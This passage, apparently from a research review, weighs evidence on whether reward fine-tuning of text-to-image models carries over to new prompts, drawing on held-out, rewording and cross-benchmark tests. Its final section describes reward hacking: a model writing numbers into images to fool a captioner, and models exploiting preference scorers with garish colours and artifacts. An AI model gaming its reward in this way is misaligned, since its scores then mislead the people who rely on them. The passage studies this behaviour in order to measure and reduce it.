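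| HPSv2, AlignProp | 2.74 → 3.30 | 2.86 → 3.32 | 82% |

All six models kept at least half of their gain on new prompts, and most kept much more. With the HPSv2 reward, AlignProp scored slightly higher on the new prompts than on the training prompts, but the base model's score rose more, so AlignProp's gain shrank by about a fifth.

The two smallest HPSv2 gains are too small to give a reliable ratio, because with rounding alone the true share could be from about 43% to 67% for DDPO and from 50% to 100% for reward-weighted regression. A bigger limitation is that the split was random, so the new HPSv2 prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts and resemble them in style and length. Every case also used the same reward for training and evaluation.

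In a separate study with models trained on HPSv2, people judged AlignProp's image more consistent with the text than the base model's in 65.6% of comparisons, and better in quality in 79.2%. So the higher scores corresponded to improvements people could see. However, the published results don't separate new prompts from training prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether the gains carry over.

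### New objects, larger numbers and new words

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view because they deliberately held back part of the task. In their main test, they trained a model on 60 object classes and then tested it on the other 20. They claim that the model had learned number, colour and spatial relations in a form that also works for other objects.

Overall accuracy on the held-out classes rose from 64% to 90%. The results for each task are more informative, because some tasks were much harder for the base model than others. The table compares the gains with those in the main experiment, which used all the classes. It leaves out single objects, which the base model already drew almost perfectly.

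| Task | Held-out classes, base → fine-tuned | Gain in points | Gain in the main experiment | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 73% → 94% | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Colour of one object | 87% → 97% | 10 | 11 | 91% |
| Separate colours for two objects | 47% → 77% | 30 | 34 | 88% |
| Position | 26% → 84% | 58 | 75 | 77% |
| Counting | 53% → 86% | 33 | 45 | 73% |

The position result is the most impressive. The base model put the held-out objects in the right place about a quarter of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so in more than four fifths of images, although it had never been rewarded for placing any of them. It must have become better at following phrases like "left of" and "above", or at least at drawing images that the detector classifies that way, because memorising where particular objects go can't explain the gain.

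Like the overall share of 81%, these figures are approximate because the two gains come from different training runs. The loss looks larger when measured by error rates. In the main experiment, the fine-tuned model got 1% of position images wrong, compared with 16% on the held-out classes. For counting, the error rates were 5% and 14%. Someone who needs a reliable model would care about that difference, even though most of the improvement carried over.

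A second test held back numbers. The model trained on prompts for two, three or four objects, then had to draw five or six. Its accuracy rose from the base model's 13% to 48%. How this compares with the carry-over to new objects depends on the measure:

| Counting test | Base | Fine-tuned | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four objects, main experiment | 50% | 95% | 45 | 90% |
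| Held-out classes | 53% | 86% | 33 | 70% |
| Five or six objects | 13% | 48% | 35 | 40% |

Scores on prompts with larger numbers, which fine-tuning had not covered, rose by about as many points as scores on prompts with new objects, or slightly more. After fine-tuning, the model could generate five or six objects about as reliably as the base model generated two to four. However, its scores on larger numbers had started much lower, and it still failed on more than half of those images.

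It is also unclear what the model learned that helped with larger numbers. It may have learned to represent quantity better. Or it may have learned to draw objects whole and well apart, which makes them easier to count at any number and lets the model use a representation of "five" that the base model already had. Even the second would be a general skill for practical purposes, since the user would still get the right number of clocks.

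The text-rendering experiment is a milder test of the same idea. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, all asking for a sign with particular words on it, and accuracy on the test prompts rose from 59% to 92%. The two sets were similar, since the same language model wrote both and only the words on the sign changed. But an image model can't draw a new phrase by reproducing the picture of an old one, because it has to put the right letters in the right order. The gain is therefore hard to explain as memorisation of whole prompts.

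### Other benchmarks and other judges

All of these tests used the same template and judge as training. Liu and colleagues therefore took the model from their main experiment, which was trained only on GenEval-style prompts, and tested it on T2I-CompBench++, which uses different objects and a different judge.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Base | Fine-tuned | Change | Did the training reward cover it? |
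|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.26 | Yes |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.08 | Yes |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.04 | Yes |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.07 | No |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.05 | No |
| Other relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.00 | No |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.01 | No |

This is the strongest single result for the favourable view. Five of the seven scores rose clearly, including two for skills the reward had never measured, and the score for 2D position nearly doubled. There would be little reason to expect any of these gains if fine-tuning had only taught the model to score well with one detector on one set of templates.

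The result also supports a narrower reading, that training mostly improves what it rewards. More than half of the total gain across the seven categories came from 2D position, and position prompts made up 7 of every 17 training prompts, the largest share of any task. Some improvement did spread to neighbouring skills, but it was weaker there. The model closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score on 2D position, 20% on number and 19% on colour, but only 12% on 3D position and 11% on shape.

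The two flat categories are less informative than they look. All four models with a published score for other relations, including the fine-tuned one, fall between 0.313 and 0.320, so that category hardly distinguishes between models. The drop in texture is small and could be noise, because it comes from a single trained model with no error estimate. The comparison also leaves out the benchmark's eighth category, complex combinations, which is probably the closest to what people type into an image generator.

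We can't calculate a retained share here because the judge changed, but we can for another model in the same paper, which was trained on PickScore with a KL penalty. Its PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31 on the task's test prompts and from 22.34 to 23.53 on DrawBench, a more varied prompt set. The model and judge are the same in both comparisons, and the gain on DrawBench is 75% of the gain on the test prompts. Two automatic preference scores that the model was not trained on also rose on DrawBench, ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28 and UnifiedReward from 3.33 to 3.66. They probably favor some of the same image features as PickScore, so they are only partly independent of it.

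Models trained on narrow, rule-based rewards with a KL penalty did not get worse overall on DrawBench. The GenEval-trained model's PickScore barely changed, from 22.34 to 22.37, while its UnifiedReward score rose from 3.33 to 3.51 and its aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25. The model trained on signs showed a similar pattern, with a UnifiedReward score of 3.42 and an aesthetic score of 5.32. Neither training reward measured human preference, so the small rises in preference scores suggest that some of what the models learned about following prompts also helped on other prompts.

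Discrete flow models, which represent an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, have shown gains of the same size. Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to these models in *dFlowGRPO*. At each step, the network predicts the final value of every token, and each token then either keeps its current value or changes to another. The probability of a step is the product of the individual token probabilities, so GRPO can use it much as it uses the probability of a Gaussian step in an ordinary flow model. The base model, FUDOKI, rose from 61% to 93% on GenEval, the same 32-point gain as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and from 20.87 to 23.00 on PickScore.

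Wan and colleagues also scored their models on DrawBench with measures that hadn't served as the reward, and found no clear sign of reward hacking, even after training without a KL penalty. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' GenEval-trained model lost a lot of image quality on DrawBench without the penalty. The damage to other prompts may therefore depend on the model and the details of training as well as the reward. The GenEval figures again show success on prompts like those used in training, so they add little evidence on whether the gains carry over.

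### How far this evidence reaches

The most obvious objection is that most of the new prompts closely resemble the training prompts. When a held-out noun appears in a familiar template, the fine-tuned model only has to combine a known object with an instruction used in training. Fan and colleagues' prompts differ from the training prompts by a single word, and even the prompt for a duck taking an exam uses an animal from the training list and the usual sentence form. None of these experiments changes a prompt's wording while keeping its content the same, and much of the evidence for the rival view comes from tests that do.

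Supporters can reply that the model still improved on T2I-CompBench++, which changes the objects and much of the wording at once. They can add that many users only need the gains to carry over to mildly different prompts. A shop that fine-tunes a model on 60 products and then adds 20 more would be quite happy with the results on held-out classes.

The second objection is that the detector that scored the held-out objects and the larger numbers also provided the reward. If the model learned to draw objects in the way the detector recognises most easily, its scores would rise on new classes too. Liu and colleagues didn't have people check the images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 26-point gain on held-out classes came from this.

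The cross-benchmark result is again the main answer, and a fairly good one, because success on GenEval doesn't guarantee success on T2I-CompBench++. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which takes its scores from other papers, the autoregressive image model Janus-Pro-7B got 79% on GenEval's position task but only 0.157 on 2D position in T2I-CompBench++. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got just 24% on the GenEval task but 0.285 on the T2I-CompBench++ one. The two tests evidently measure somewhat different things, so the fact that fine-tuning on one raised the score on the other is some evidence that the gains carry over. It isn't conclusive, because T2I-CompBench++ also relies partly on object detectors, and clearly separated, conventional-looking objects are probably easier for any detector to recognize.

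All five GenEval-trained models in the comparison by Tan and colleagues got worse on other benchmarks, which is the hardest evidence for supporters to explain. Liu and colleagues used different benchmarks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they can't both be typical of how GenEval-trained models perform on unfamiliar prompts.

Supporters would say that careless training causes the failures and a well-chosen KL penalty prevents them. They may be right, since the penalty made a large difference on DrawBench, but the claim that the gains carry over is then weaker because it depends on how the model was trained. Fine-tuning can teach a model skills that work on new objects, somewhat larger numbers and at least one other benchmark. The same kind of training can also make a model worse on prompts that don't follow the training templates, and we can't tell which has happened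 from a high GenEval score.

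## The case that the gains depend on the training prompts

In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest version of the view that the gains depend on the training prompts. They argue that fine-tuned models pick up surface patterns in those prompts instead of learning what the words mean for the picture. A model that correctly draws "a photo of four giraffes" might then fail when the same request is worded differently.

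### The rewording test

Wang and colleagues tested existing models, with no new training, on standard test prompts and then on versions rewritten by Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. They compared a base model, Stable Diffusion 3, with models fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. Like Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT trains a model on its own images, but it contrasts good images with bad ones and doesn't need the probability of each denoising step.

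Each score below is for the original prompts first and the reworded prompts second. The retained shares follow from these scores.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT | Retained share, Flow-GRPO | Retained share, DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.92 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 53% | 47% |
| Text rendering | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 80% | 80% |
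| PickScore | 22.30 → 22.34 | 23.33 → 23.13 | 23.63 → 23.21 | 77% | 65% |
| HPSv2 | 26.95 → 27.67 | – | 31.78 → 30.66 | – | 62% |
| UnifiedReward | 2.98 → 3.14 | – | 3.39 → 3.27 | – | 31% |

On GenEval, rewording the prompts cuts Flow-GRPO's lead over the base model from 34 points to 18, and DiffusionNFT's from 30 to 14. The base model scores 5 points higher on the reworded prompts, while each fine-tuned model scores 11 points lower, a drop far larger than the usual variation between random seeds.

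Wang and colleagues call the decline catastrophic, which seems too strong, because both fine-tuned models still beat the base model on every measure after rewording, and by a lot on GenEval. But the result matters in practice, because many commercial image generators pass each user's prompt through a rewriter that adds detail, as Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PE-OPSD*. Here, such a rewriter raises the base model's score and lowers the Flow-GRPO model's by 11 points.

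Rewording the prompts hurts text rendering much less than GenEval. GPT-4o wrote Flow-GRPO's training prompts for text rendering, so their wording probably varied more than GenEval's six templates. That would fit the idea that narrow wording causes the problem, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The preference scores are harder to interpret because the models that produce them also take the prompt as input, so the scores depend on whether those models are given the original or the reworded prompt.

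### An uncertain base model

The retained shares are correct only if both methods started from Stable Diffusion 3. Flow-GRPO probably didn't, because its starting point was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a published GenEval score of 0.63, while the base model in the rewording test scored 0.58.

Wang and colleagues generated larger images than the Flow-GRPO team, which might explain some of that gap. However, when Zhang and Liu (2026) raised the resolution of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the same 1024 pixels in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, its score changed by less than two points. The base row may therefore describe an earlier model in the same family.

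This could change the retained share a lot. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.74. With those figures as the base, Flow-GRPO's lead would shrink from 29 points to 7, a retained share of 23%. This estimate is unfair because it combines results from two rewriters, and the better one might also have helped the fine-tuned model. But it shows that the true share could be well below 53%. A proper calculation needs scores for the correct base model on the same rewritten prompts.

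### What the rewriter may have changed

Wang and colleagues describe the new prompts as paraphrases with the same meaning, but the rewriter is meant to enhance prompts. To take two invented examples, it could turn "a photo of four giraffes" into "four tall giraffes on a golden savannah at sunset, with acacia trees behind them", which changes the length and content as well as the wording. It could also write "a small herd of giraffes", which omits the number that the detector checks for. The test used only one family of rewriters, and Wang and colleagues report no human check that the rewrites kept the original requirements.

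Lost requirements would hurt a good model more than a weak one, since a weak model would have failed many of those prompts anyway. Suppose the rewriter ruins 12% of the GenEval prompts and the rewording has no other effect on the fine-tuned models. Flow-GRPO would then fall from 0.92 to 0.81 and DiffusionNFT from 0.88 to 0.77, which match their actual scores. The base model would have to rise from 0.58 to about 0.72 on the intact prompts to reach its score of 0.63. That 14-point gain isn't much larger than the 11 or 12 points that Lin and colleagues measured with their rewriter. So the GenEval results are compatible with no prompt overfitting.

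This doesn't show that the rewriter ruined 12% of the prompts, but another experiment in the same paper makes some damage plausible. Wang and colleagues also tested FLUX.1-Kontext, which edits pictures according to instructions. Before they fine-tuned it, its average score fell from 1.19 to 1.01 when Qwen2.5-VL rewrote the instructions, and its score on edits that change an object's attributes fell from 1.15 to 0.48. So a rewriter from this family can lower a model's score even when the model hasn't overfitted to Wang and colleagues' training prompts.

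The quality of the rewriter also makes a big difference. Lin and colleagues tried three on the same model, Z-Image-Turbo:

| Rewriter | Average prompt length in tokens | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.737 |
| PromptEnhancer-7B | 198 | 0.746 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 153 | 0.850 |
| PromptEnhancer-32B | 156 | 0.859 |

The smallest rewriter produced the longest prompts but brought almost no improvement. Z-Image-Turbo's developers had already used reinforcement learning in its training, and good rewriting still raised its score by 11 to 12 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model worse at handling enhanced prompts. The problem may be specific to models trained on a few templates.

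The base model, Stable Diffusion 3, is also sensitive to wording. Wang and colleagues describe it as linguistically robust because its score held up or rose when the ordinary Qwen rewriter changed the prompts. But it scored 0.77 with a rewriter they had trained for a different image model, and 0.83 with one trained specifically for it. Overall, its GenEval score varies by 25 points depending on the phrasing. The fine-tuned models may depend more on one phrasing, but fine-tuning didn't create the sensitivity.

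A better test would have people discard every rewrite that adds, drops or blurs a requirement. It would also run the remaining prompts through a strong model that had never trained on GenEval's templates. If that model also lost 11 points, the rewriter would be the cause of the drop.

### Training on many wordings

To address this, Wang and colleagues propose varying the wording of prompts during training. A second reason for doing so is that GRPO learns from differences between images in a group, and newer models produce very similar images for a fixed prompt. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, FLUX.1-dev's images for one prompt scored 0.92 to 0.93 with each other, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rewriting the prompt lowered FLUX.1-dev's score to about 0.85.

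In PromptRL, a language model and an image model train together. Each round works as follows:

1. The trainer takes one original prompt and plans a group of $n=8$ images.
2. The image model generates $m=2$ of them from the original wording, with different starting noise.
3. The language model, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, writes a new version of the prompt for each of the other six, and the image model generates those too.
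4. The reward model scores all eight images, and GRPO compares each score with the average of the whole group.
5. The image model learns from all eight images. The language model learns only from the six rewrites, so it becomes more likely to produce wordings that lead to high rewards.

No gradient passes between the two models. The language model also receives a reward for putting its answer in the required format, so the program can find the new prompt.

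The number of images with the original wording matters. Wang and colleagues trained with four values of $m$ and tested each image model on the original GenEval prompts, without a rewriter.

| Original-wording images per group of eight | Overall GenEval score | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

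Surprisingly, including one original prompt is worse than including none. Wang and colleagues explain that the language model quickly finds wordings that suit the image model better, so the single image from the original prompt keeps getting a negative advantage. With two such images, they say, the originals can compete with each other.

An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose that every image from a rewritten prompt earns a reward of 0.9, and that an image from the original prompt earns 0.9 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. The advantages of the original-wording images are then:

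| Images from the original wording | Advantage |
|---|---|
| One, which fails | −2.65 |
| One, which succeeds | 0 |
| Two, of which one succeeds | +0.38 for the success, −2.65 for the failure |
| Two, which both fail | −1.73 each |

A single image from the original prompt either counts against that wording or has no effect on training. With two images, a success can get a positive advantage because the other image's failure lowers the average. This explanation is plausible, but it only works if the original wording succeeds fairly often, since two failures would both still get negative advantages. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for each setting, so the size of the dip at $m=1$ is uncertain.

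The model that trained with no original prompts is arguably better evidence of prompt overfitting than the rewording test. It was tested on the standard prompts, so rewriting could not have distorted them. It had trained on the same tasks with the same reward, yet it scored 11 points lower than the model that saw some original prompts, and about two thirds of the difference came from position. What it had learned about placing objects from longer descriptions carried over poorly to "left of" in a short template. Another possible explanation is that the language model described the layout so thoroughly that the image model had less to learn.

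### How well the remedy works

PromptRL scores 0.94 on GenEval without a rewriter and 0.97 with its own, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO in the same table. However, PromptRL starts from FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, while Flow-GRPO's base model has about 2.5 billion, so we can't tell from these scores how much the varied wording helped.

Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev in the ordinary way, with fixed prompts and twice as many generated images, and this is the fairer comparison:

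| Training of FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, twice the images | 0.93 | 0.93 | 23.85 |
| PromptRL, no rewriter in the test | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
| PromptRL, its own rewriter in the test | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

Without a rewriter, PromptRL's advantage on GenEval is one point, which is within normal variation. It reaches that level with half as many images, and it is clearly better at text. But the comparison doesn't test the model trained on fixed prompts with reworded ones, so it doesn't measure the weakness PromptRL was meant to fix.

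In the only test with an unfamiliar rewriter, Wang and colleagues replaced PromptRL's own language model with Qwen-3, and the GenEval score dropped from 0.97 to 0.88, lower than with no rewriting at all. They attribute the drop to the two models adapting to each other and consider it acceptable because they intend the models to work as a pair. But it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an image model that can handle whatever people type. Training with one language model's phrasing seems to have widened the range of wordings familiar to the image model without making it robust to wording in general.

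### Familiar wording, unfamiliar objects

Prompt overfitting could mean that a model has memorised particular prompts, or that it depends on a template or vocabulary. Zhang and Liu found some evidence against memorisation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO only on position prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", using 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes. Of the 59 test prompts that combined two of those 60 classes, 50 had appeared in training and nine had not. After 78,000 training images, the model succeeded on 53% of images in both groups. Nine prompts is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on a prompt helped.

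New objects did make a difference. After 95,000 images, these were the success rates:

| Objects in the prompt | Base model | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the training set | 17% | 54% | 37 |
| Both held out | 17% | 42% | 25 |

The model kept 68% of its gain on the held-out objects, a little less than the 77% for position in Flow-GRPO's own test with held-out objects. The 68% figure is more trustworthy because both gains come from the same trained model. The held-out objects are also slightly harder to place. The released Flow-GRPO model, which trained on all 80 classes, scored 89% on them and 94% on the others. This difference in difficulty accounts for only a small part of the gap.

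Neither group's score changed much over the last 17,000 images, so the gap didn't seem about to close. But this was a single run with a much smaller budget than the released model's, and Zhang and Liu don't know whether longer training would close the gap. All the prompts also used the same template, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the wording changes.

### Other kinds of prompt

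If the gains depend on the training prompts, they should shrink further on requests of a completely different kind. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPilot*, appear to show this. They compared Flow-GRPO and T2I-R1, a reward-fine-tuned autoregressive image model, with Qwen-Image, which they used without further training. One comparison covered four sets of 128 prompts each: long, dense descriptions (DPG-Bench), charts and tables (TableVisBench), combinations of objects (T2I-CompBench) and detailed instructions (TIIF-Bench). Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

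| Prompts and measure | Qwen-Image | Flow-GRPO | T2I-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench, correct objects | 82.7 | 67.5 | 77.4 |
| DPG-Bench, realism | 44.4 | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| TableVisBench, correct text | 39.1 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| T2I-CompBench, correct objects | 94.5 | 71.5 | 86.6 |
| TIIF-Bench, correct objects | 89.5 | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| TIIF-Bench, physical plausibility | 35.7 | 28.5 | 19.6 |

Flow-GRPO scored below Qwen-Image on all 13 measures for these prompts, and T2I-R1 scored below it on 12. However, the Flow-GRPO model was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and T2I-R1 from Janus-Pro, and the comparison doesn't include either base model. Flow-GRPO could have improved its base model on all of these prompts and still scored below Qwen-Image, which is a stronger model to begin with. The table therefore can't show that fine-tuning made anything worse, or even that the gains disappeared.

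The AdaPilot results also call for caution because AdaPilot is a competing method and its developers ran the baselines themselves. It is an agent that inspects each image and rewrites the prompt for an unchanged image model. The published settings give a learning rate for Flow-GRPO but not its reward or training prompts. Some of the results also look odd. On six further datasets, Flow-GRPO's average human-preference score was 10.0, compared with 53.7 for Qwen-Image and 45.1 for T2I-R1. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used different prompts, Flow-GRPO scored slightly above Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on a preference measure from the same family. A fault in the setup or an unusually damaged version of the model could explain the difference.

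The losses that Tan and colleagues found after training on the GenEval reward are much stronger evidence for the cautious view, because their comparison includes the base models. However, either the prompts or the detector could have caused those losses. An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that narrow prompts can be enough to limit the gains. Their method trains the image model without a reward model. Given a short prompt, the image model learns to imitate what a copy of itself does with an enhanced version of that prompt. Training on GenEval prompts alone worked well on GenEval but carried over poorly to GenEval 2, while training on a mixture of prompts from both worked well on both. Since there was no detector to exploit, the choice of prompts is the more likely cause of the poor transfer.

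Long prompts are not necessarily a problem. After training on the mixture with short prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 83.8 on DPG-Bench, compared with 83.9 before. *PromptEcho* (2026) has a more direct comparison for reinforcement learning, between Qwen-Image-2512 before and after fine-tuning. In six examples with long, detailed prompts, the fine-tuned model got more of the colours, quantities, textures and poses right, but its developers selected those examples, so they don't show how often it did better.

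Base models already have trouble with some logically equivalent prompts. *MetaLogic* (2025) compared the images that FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3 produced for pairs of prompts with the same logical content. The images disagreed in 54% of cases when only the order of the parts changed, as in "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat". The rate was 59% for pairs based on De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B". These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the common errors included changes in object position, which don't matter if the prompt doesn't specify positions. Even so, some of the variation that rewording causes in a fine-tuned model's images will come from its base model.

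Typing errors are similar. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL with small spelling changes, chosen to move the text encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the correct caption. With a more robust text encoder, Stable Diffusion XL's images were clearly a better match for the original caption, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the encoder. A model fine-tuned with a frozen encoder would therefore inherit its base model's trouble with misspelled prompts. Neither study compares a model before and after reward fine-tuning, so they don't show whether fine-tuning makes these weaknesses worse.

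## The case that the gains belong to the reward, not to the images

When Black and colleagues rewarded a model for drawing the number of animals named in the prompt, the model learned to write the number into the picture. The reward compared the prompt with LLaVA's description of the image, and the written number influenced that description, so the score could rise without any improvement in counting.

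That was in 2023, and a detector like GenEval's wouldn't count a written number as animals. But sceptics think subtler versions of the same problem explain much of the apparent progress in fine-tuned models. If they are right, a gain can carry over to new prompts and still be worth little, because the images didn't improve.

The DDPO experiments on file size show how training finds the easiest way to increase a reward. When rewarded for images that compress well, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and when rewarded for images that compress badly, it added fine noise and sharp edges. Neither result counts as cheating, because file size was the actual goal.

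The cartoon look of the animals washing dishes is harder to judge. Black and colleagues suggest that the base model's training pictures mostly showed such scenes as cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, part of the improvement came from making images easier for LLaVA to describe. They chose not to study over-optimisation of the reward, but called it important future work.

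### Why training favours the reward's mistakes

Developers only know how accurate a reward model is on the kinds of images they tested. ImageReward's 65% agreement with annotators, for example, applies to images like those the annotators ranked. Fine-tuning produces images that look less and less like them, so the reward model's inputs undergo a distribution shift even if the prompts stay the same.

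The formula for the best possible fine-tuned model shows why this matters. Suppose the score is $r(x)=g(x)+e(x)$, where $g$ is the true quality of the image and $e$ is the reward model's error. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ is then

$$q^*(x)\ \propto\ p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)\,\exp\big(g(x)/\alpha\big)\,\exp\big(e(x)/\alpha\big)$$

If the reward model overrates an image by one point, fine-tuning makes that image more frequent by the same factor as if it really were one point better. Suppose 1% of a base model's images are garish, the reward model overrates those by half a point, and all the images are equally good otherwise. The garish share rises to 2.7% with $\alpha=0.5$ and to 60% with $\alpha=0.1$.

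This calculation assumes that the reward model's errors don't grow as the images become less familiar. In practice they may well grow, which would make the problem worse.

Such errors can also carry over to new prompts. If an image model learns to add rich colours to everything because the reward model favours them, it will keep most of its gain on new prompts when the same reward model scores the results.

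### Four rewards on one model

The most direct evidence comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They used the same training prompts each time and varied the reward:

- HPS, the Human Preference Score
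- Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked eight automatic scores along the way. These are the main changes in the smaller version of the model, which has a billion parameters:

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
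|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA (image quality) |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both rewards, more moderately | No clear pattern reported |

Three of the eight scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The PickScore result is the hardest to reconcile with trust in preference rewards, because PickScore and HPS are both based on human choices between images. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

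The images changed in ways that fit the scores. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, which work against prompts for gloomy or rough pictures. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes with the objects in the centre, which are presumably easier to check. Under every reward, the images often had artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head.

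Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the rewards penalise artifacts. Each pair came from a single prompt and contained one image that people had judged free of artifacts and one that had them. A tie counts as half correct in the accuracy below.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
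| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the 53% for HPS is indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, by more than luck would easily explain. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290.

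Grounding DINO and ORM were about as accurate as HPS, but they gave both images the same score in about 70% of the pairs. When the scores differed, they were right about three times in four. In GRPO, two images with equal scores get equal advantages, so these rewards would mostly neither encourage nor discourage artifacts. HPS often gives the flawed image a higher advantage, which trains the model to make more images like it.

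ArtifactReward is the team's own remedy. It puts a yes-or-no question about unrealistic artifacts to Qwen2.5-VL, and the reward is the probability of "no":

$$R=\frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}}+p_{\mathrm{no}}}$$

The weights of Qwen2.5-VL stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. A search procedure starts with a simple question and finds images that Qwen2.5-VL misclassifies when given that question. A language model then revises the question in light of those mistakes, and the procedure keeps the best versions. The final question mentions faults such as odd lighting and badly blended objects, and it excludes deliberate artistic styles. The search needed only about 200 labelled images. But Hong and colleagues don't report keeping those images separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% may be too high.

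Hong and colleagues found that training on the existing rewards did not meaningfully raise the ArtifactReward score. This means that training failed to remove artifacts, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning creates them or makes them more common.

### Better results on prompts outside the training set

The same paper contains the most important evidence against the sceptics. Hong and colleagues tested their models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that call for general knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. None of the models had trained on WISE. GPT-4o, which had provided none of the rewards, judged the images. The overall score is weighted 70% for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for beauty.

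The team also included T2I-R1, which combines HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM with a fourth reward based on questions about the image. They repeated the comparison on a seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
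| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

Every fine-tuned version of the smaller model beat the base model, even the one trained only on HPS. Training on HPS alone improved more than the images' aesthetics, raising consistency from 0.242 to 0.296 and realism from 0.355 to 0.452. If the model had only learned to exploit HPS, it would be hard to explain why GPT-4o rated its images as more faithful to unfamiliar prompts.

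The larger model's results fit the sceptical view much better. Training on HPS alone raised its beauty score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475, leaving its overall score below the base model's. Training on Grounding DINO made almost no difference. On LMM4LMM, a second benchmark with different judges, HPS training again raised the smaller model's score and lowered the larger one's.

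One possible explanation is that a weak model has many obvious faults, and almost any reasonable reward will reduce some of them. A stronger model has fewer, so training is more likely to raise the score by exploiting the reward's mistakes. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish this, but if it's true, the problem would be worse for modern models, which are far stronger than either version of Janus-Pro.

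Mixed rewards did better than HPS or Grounding DINO alone at both sizes, probably because an image that exploits one reward often scores badly on another. Adding ArtifactReward raised the overall score in all ten comparisons. Realism rose in all ten, as expected from a reward for realistic images, and consistency rose in nine, though sometimes by very little. These results suggest that much of the problem comes from what a single reward doesn't measure, and that a broader reward can also improve scores from other judges.

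### How small differences become large updates

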